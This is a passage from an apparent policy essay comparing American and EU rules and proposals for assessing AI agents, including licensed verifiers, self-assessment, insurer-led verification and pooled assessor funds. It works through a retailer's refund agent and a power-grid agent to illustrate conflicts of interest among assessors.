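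The bill's sections on audits and IVOs also don't limit advisory work or require rotation. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs and could add both restrictions. Before granting a licence, the department would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry. A congressional watchdog would report every year on whether the licensed IVOs are independent in practice.

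### Other American rules and proposals

The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) sets up a voluntary pilot from October 2027 to March 2031, in which the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs. The act became law on 19 May 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *An Act Concerning Consumer Protection, Cannabis, Data Privacy, Fire Inspections* (2026). Applicants must describe their policies for avoiding conflicts of interest, but the act doesn't prescribe the content of those policies.

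A company with a verified model may use the verification as evidence if a private party sues it for injury or property damage, but not against the state. The pilot isn't limited to the largest developers, and an IVO must reassess a model after a material change in how a company deploys it, so the scheme applies more directly to deployed agents than the Illinois law does. It would still have little effect in the case of the refund agent, because money lost to fraudulent claims probably wouldn't count as property damage.

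Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill that relies on evaluators who must register with the Commerce Department but don't need a licence. AI companies could pay them as long as the payment doesn't depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Evaluators who found an imminent risk of a major catastrophe would have to report it within 72 hours.

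Registration would let new evaluators start work sooner, which matters when there are few of them, but it would also make it harder for the government to keep out evaluators with conflicts of interest. Hashim, in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026), calls Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic has said it will revise the draft after criticism from safety advocates (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

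An older local rule, New York City's Local Law 144, does apply to deployers. It requires employers that screen job candidates with automated tools to have those tools audited for bias every year. The city's rules disqualify any auditor that helped develop, distribute or use the tool, so employers cannot audit the tools they use.

### Self-assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act relies heavily on self-assessment. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, in credit scoring and as safety components of electricity or water supplies. For most of these uses, the provider checks its own compliance and signs a declaration, with no outside body involved, though some biometric systems need an outside assessment. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name.

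These duties were due to apply from August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. Companies that use high-risk systems must monitor them and assign people to oversee them. A retailer that built its own agent could count as a provider, but handling refunds isn't on the high-risk list.

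| Law or proposal | Status | Who must have an assessment | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois act | Law, with audits from 2028 | Large developers | An auditor the developer hires |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in committee | Large developers, with extra duties for the very largest | A hired auditor, plus a licensed IVO for the very largest |
| Connecticut pilot | Law, starting in October 2027 | Nobody, since it is voluntary | An IVO approved by the state |
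| Anthropic's draft | Under revision | Developers of the most advanced models | A registered evaluator |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | In force | Employers that use automated hiring tools | An auditor with no part in the tool |
| EU AI Act | Law, with high-risk duties from December 2027 | Providers of high-risk systems | Usually the provider itself |

None of these rules would require the retailer to have its refund agent assessed. The Illinois act and the FRONTIER Act define "deploy" as making a model available to somebody else, so a retailer that only uses a rented model isn't deploying it under either act. If the agent is assessed, it will be because a contract, such as the insurer's policy, requires it.

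### Testing in-house and publishing the results

In-house testers know the agent best, and if the company must publish what they find, outsiders can examine the methods and compare the results with later losses. Illinois, which also uses audits, requires large developers to publish summaries of their own catastrophic risk assessments before releasing a new model and to disclose how much outsiders took part.

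The Illinois act bans materially false or misleading statements about such risks, but exempts those that are reasonable and made in good faith. The exemption is fair, since honest testers make mistakes. But it also means the ban deters deliberate concealment much more than the sincere bias psychologists describe.

Publishing every test run is more useful than only disclosing a conflict of interest, which made advice worse in some experiments. A reader who sees that the retailer never tried thirty small claims can ask for that test. Self-assessment with published test runs is enough when the deployer bears nearly all of the loss, but not for an insurer or customer who cannot tell whether the published record is complete.

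### Letting companies choose their assessor

Supporters of independent verification organizations want private firms to compete to verify AI systems against goals set by the government. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes this approach, argues in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that the builder, the tester and the standard-setter should be three separate bodies. Private firms can hire specialists, and they can update their methods faster than a legislature can rewrite a law. Brundage and colleagues also want private auditors, commercial and non-profit, with deep and secure access to confidential information.

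According to an article in Fortune (2026), most expertise in the safety of advanced AI is now inside the companies that build it. A legal requirement for verification would create jobs for such experts elsewhere. It could also help insurers, which have no trusted outside source for judging catastrophic risks.

In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2026) makes the opposing case. He expects competition to make IVOs lenient, because developers can choose the one that is easiest to satisfy. A failed California bill, SB 813, would have made the problem worse by protecting verified developers from some lawsuits, giving them a reason to do only what was needed to earn that protection.

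Supporters answer that the government can revoke a lenient IVO's licence. Weil replies that the government would need expertise to spot leniency, and that IVOs are used because it lacks that expertise. This objection is only partly right, because repeating a sample of tests takes less expertise than designing a whole assessment. A modest public laboratory could therefore catch false results, but it would have much more trouble recognising that an IVO had never looked for an unfamiliar kind of fault.

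The separation that Fathom describes is also incomplete in practice. In Connecticut, each IVO proposes its own measures, targets and definition of acceptable risk, which the state approves. Applicants under the FRONTIER Act would also propose their own benchmarks and methods. An IVO that wanted business could propose a standard its future clients would easily meet.

Weil explains why a similar arrangement works for Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical goods at the manufacturers' expense. The buyers are usually the ones a fault would hurt, so they insist on a mark they can trust. Likewise, the refund agent's insurer would pay for some of the fraud, and it can refuse a certificate from a lenient assessor. People who live near a power station run by an AI agent could also be hurt by a fault, but they cannot refuse the certificate.

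### Assigned assessors and a common fund

If the deployer neither picks the assessor nor pays it directly, the assessor won't get more work by being lenient. In Gujarat, assigning pollution auditors at random, paying them centrally and rechecking their work greatly reduced false reports.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a fund of this kind for AI developers. Companies would contribute perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for each of the largest. An independent non-profit would run the fund, decide who qualifies as an assessor, and choose and pay each company's assessor. Assessors would rotate after a set period and could report attempted interference through a protected channel.

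The plan also covers conflicts that don't show up in fees. An assessor who used to work for an AI company may own shares in it that they can't sell yet, or may hope to work there again. A fund that ignored these ties could assign an assessor with a large personal stake in the verdict.

The weak point of a fund for assessors is that developers could control its money. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry group, provide the first capital. As long as contributions are voluntary, the companies could together stop paying if the assessors were too strict. A compulsory levy, like the one that pays for most of the American audit regulator's work, would be safer.

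Deployers could pay for assessments through a shared fund. If 500 retailers each paid £2,000 a year, the fund would have £1 million. At £50,000 for a full assessment of one agent, it could pay for 20, so each retailer would have a 4% chance of being assessed each year. If the fund instead repeated a tenth of the tests each retailer had already run, at £5,000 per agent, it could recheck 200 agents and the chance would rise to 40%. It would still need some full assessments to look for frauds that the retailers' own tests had missed. Insurers could make membership of the fund a condition of cover.

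### Government testing

A public body can assess an agent without the risk of losing a client. Parliament or Congress can give the body the power to demand access, and the body may know of attacks that security agencies keep secret. It can also act on what it finds, which private assessors usually can't.

The American government has begun to review new models from the leading developers, but only with their agreement. President Trump set up the voluntary process through a June 2026 executive order, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A developer that dislikes the terms can decline, so the reviewers depend on its goodwill almost as much as a paid assessor would.

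No government could test every retailer's agent. Public testers would do more good by assessing the few agents that could cause severe harm and rechecking a sample of private certificates for the rest. Governments also use AI agents. A tax office that certified its own agent would face the same self-review threat as a retailer that did so, so its testers should not report to the officials who run the agent.

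### Making insurers responsible

Weil would rather require AI developers to buy liability insurance and let insurers do the verifying. An insurer has to pay claims if it underestimates a risk and loses the customer if it overestimates it. The insurer would also monitor the developer after signing the policy, and could require fixes as a condition of renewal. It might hire the same specialists as an independent verification organization (IVO), but they would work for a company that loses money if their assessments are wrong.

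Insurers have helped assess the safety of other technologies. According to Weil, fire insurers backed Underwriters Laboratories when it began in 1894, because they would have to pay if badly made electrical equipment burned down a building. Insurers also developed boiler inspections. Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* reports that smaller AI companies buy insurance to win business customers, and that some insurers already require them to install safeguards before covering them.

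However, an insurer has its own conflicts of interest, because its financial incentive is to prevent only the losses it insures. If the refund agent wrongly refuses honest customers, the retailer saves money and the insurer receives no claim. An insurer might even welcome a change that stopped a little fraud by refusing many valid refund requests.

The policy limit causes a larger gap. Suppose a fault in an AI agent has a 1% chance each year of causing $2 billion of damage, and the deployer is insured for up to $50 million. A $1 million test would halve that chance.

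| | Total expected damage | Insurer's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Without the test | $20m | $0.5m |
| With the test | $10m | $0.25m |
| Saving from the test | $10m | $0.25m |

For society, the test is well worth its cost, but the insurer would lose money by paying for it. Weil accepts that private insurance can't handle the most extreme risks. He proposes that insurers disclose their risk assessments and be liable for false ones, and that public oversight continue for risks that premiums don't reflect. He also suggests making all the leading developers share the cost of a catastrophe caused by any one of them, as American nuclear operators do.

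Under his plan, the government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers can pay, which he thinks would take no expertise in AI. Checking an insurer's finances doesn't have to take any, but setting the minimum for an agent with access to a power grid means estimating how much damage it could do, which requires some knowledge of the agent.

Insurers may also refuse the risk. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the American think tank CSIS, describes insurers preparing to exclude AI from policies at renewal. An insurer that doesn't cover a kind of harm has no reason to test for it. CSIS recommends a public database of AI incidents, because insurers lack the data on past losses they need to set prices. It also recommends licensed IVOs, so it sees insurance and outside verification as complementary, whereas Weil sees insurers taking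 over the verifier's job.

A blog post from LawAI, a legal research institute, responds to the scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who doubt that insurers will set prices that reward safety. The post raises the possibility that insurers will protect policyholders through legal manoeuvring rather than reduce harm. Its answer is generally hopeful, but its author works for AIUC and so has an interest in that conclusion.

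Mandatory insurance would work best for losses that are fairly likely, easy to trace and within the policy limit. The insurer's assessment of an agent should inform the premium it charges. Other people should be more cautious about relying on that assessment, because it may leave out harm that falls on them.

### What each assessor may do

Much of the dispute about independence comes from treating testing, advice and certification as one job. Testing benefits from inside knowledge and advice makes agents safer, so there is little reason to restrict who does either. The case for restricting who certifies agents is stronger, because other people act on a certification without being able to check the work behind it.

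| Assessor | Test | Advise the deployer | Certify to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer's own team | Yes, before launch and after every change | Yes | No, but it should share its results |
| Developer of the underlying model | Yes | Yes | No, neither the model nor agents built on it |
| Consultant that built the safeguards | Yes, as part of the job | Yes | Not while its design is in use |
| Outsider the deployer chooses and pays | Yes | It may explain faults but not design the fixes | Yes, if possible harm is limited and someone rechecks a sample |
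| Outsider that someone else assigns or a pool pays | Yes | It may explain faults but not design the fixes | Yes, including for agents that could do severe harm |
| Public body | Yes, mainly high-risk agents and rechecks | General guidance only | Yes, where the law requires approval |
| Insurer | Yes, to set its price | It may require safeguards as a condition of cover | No, unless it discloses its stake and is liable for false statements |

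A consultancy that designs safeguards for a retailer's agent should be barred from certifying that agent for as long as the safeguards are in use, rather than for a fixed period like the EU's ban on auditors. It could still certify another retailer's agent, provided that agent didn't use the same safeguards.

A developer that earns more when customers use its model has a stake in every agent built on that model, even one it had no part in designing. The developer may understand the model better than anyone, but it can share that knowledge by giving a separate assessor its test results and explaining known weaknesses.

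The evidence is weaker for a wider ban covering all other work an assessor does for a deployer. For low-risk agents, disclosing other contracts and rechecking some of the results would be enough. For agents that could do severe harm, the wider ban is justified despite its drawbacks, because the studies of auditors' fees can't rule out a small increase in rare failures, and a single failure could be disastrous.

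A fee cap would not stop self-review, and rotation needs several qualified firms, so neither can replace these bans.

### The refund agent

The retailer and its insurer don't need a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) or a government test to assess the refund agent. They would bear most of the loss if it paid fraudulent claims, and both can read a technical report. The retailer can also take money back or change the limit once it notices a problem.

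The retailer's team should test the agent and keep a record of every run, and the consultancy should explain why it set the limit at £100. Neither should sign the certificate. The insurer can list several acceptable assessors, choose one and let the retailer pay, since one experiment suggests that who chooses the assessor matters more than who pays. The insurer can then have someone else repeat a sample of the tests without warning.

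The contract should specify which changes require a new assessment. A new underlying model, a higher refund limit or access to another payment system would require one, but a reworded greeting would not.

Customers aren't party to the contract, and neither the retailer nor the insurer would lose much if the agent refused customers' valid claims. The assessor should therefore measure wrong refusals as well as wrong payments, and a consumer regulator should be able to see the results. If the insurer were not involved and the agent could only give out small vouchers, the retailer's own tests would be enough.

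### An agent with access to a power grid

Suppose an electricity company lets an AI agent open and close switches at its substations to reroute power around a fault. A mistake could black out hospitals and homes, and the people affected would have had no say in choosing the agent's assessor.

Existing rules fit this agent badly. The Illinois audit would cover the underlying model's developer, if that company is large enough, but not the electricity company's instructions, permissions or emergency controls. In the EU, the agent would count as high-risk if it served as a safety component of the electricity supply, but its provider could still assess it without an outside assessor.

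The electricity company should test the agent extensively in a simulator, with help from the developer and any consultants. An energy regulator should then assign an outside assessor that sells nothing else to the company or its suppliers, and pay it from a levy on the industry. The assessor should report to the regulator and the company at the same time, as IVOs would under the FRONTIER Act. A public laboratory should repeat some tests and hide known faults in a copy of the system to see whether the assessor finds them.

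The regulator must also be able to restrict the agent. Until the assessor has approved it, the agent could be limited to recommending switching operations, which a human engineer would carry out. After a major change, the same limit would apply until the assessor had tested the new version. The operator would then not have to freeze the software for months or let an unassessed version control the grid.

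### Cost and scarce expertise

Outside assessment can cost more than the harm it prevents. If the refund agent pays out £3 million a year and 1% of that is wrong, the retailer loses £30,000 a year. A £50,000 assessment would cost more than it could save on fraud, but a £5,000 check of the most obvious ways to cheat the agent, such as submitting many small claims, could be worthwhile. Retailers that use the same platform could also split the cost of testing its shared parts.

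Strict rules for every agent would waste money, but cost is a weak argument against strict rules for agents used in the power grid. If a blackout would cost £100 million and a £1 million assessment cuts the yearly chance of one by two percentage points, the assessment prevents an average of £2 million in losses a year.

The shortage of experts is harder to overcome. Latham & Watkins, a law firm that advises companies on the Illinois act, expects few candidates to qualify at first. Financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while AI researchers may lack audit experience or not be independent enough. The firm suggests developers consider cybersecurity auditors, who might gain the necessary skills before 2028.

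The FRONTIER Act allows for the shortage by starting the IVO requirement a year after the government licenses the first IVO that has room for a client. IVOs could hire specialist subcontractors, who would have to meet the same conflict-of-interest rules. Experts who don't meet those rules could still explain their own designs to the assessor.

An assessor with a minor conflict of interest may be better than none for a low-risk agent, if the assessor discloses the conflict and someone rechecks its work. But if the agent would operate the power grid, a shortage of independent assessors is a reason to keep a human in control of the switches for longer.

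### Secrecy

A company may fear that an assessor will leak its code, its customers' data or a list of ways to attack its agent. To reduce this risk, Illinois lets developers keep auditors on site and limit their notes. But these limits could make an audit impossible to check, because a second assessor can't repeat tests that the first wasn't allowed to record. The Illinois act entitles the state only to a redacted copy of the audit report, so it may not learn what the auditor left out.

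The FRONTIER Act's section on IVOs strikes a better balance. Developers would have to keep their security restrictions narrow, and the IVO would have to describe in its report any serious limit on its access. The government would receive the full report and could ask for the supporting material, while the public would see a redacted version.

The same division would suit the refund agent. Publishing every fraud test would teach customers how to cheat, but the retailer can give the full record to the assessor and insurer in confidence. Customers could see the agent's error rates, the date of the tests and the changes made since then. A deployer that won't show an assessor enough evidence to support a conclusion should not get a certificate.

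### Capture of the public body

A public assessor may come to serve companies or politicians, as shown by Boeing's influence over the aviation regulator and the dispute over America's audit inspections. Moving all assessment into government would therefore replace the conflict of interest that arises when companies pay their assessors with a different one.

Giving several bodies the same information reduces the risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general could choose to receive IVO reports and could sue developers that broke the rules. A federal department that ignored a bad report would then know that state officials had read it too. The congressional watchdog would also review IVOs every year, but it would check their independence, not the department's.

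A levy set by law would protect the public body's budget better than a yearly vote or voluntary payments from industry. The body should choose some of its rechecks at random, so that neither officials nor companies can steer it away from particular agents, and it should publish how often its results differ from the private assessors'. Staff who leave should wait before joining a company they assessed. For the power-grid agent, the laboratory that repeats the tests should be separate from the regulator that picks the assessor, because otherwise a regulator that chose badly would be reviewing its own decision.
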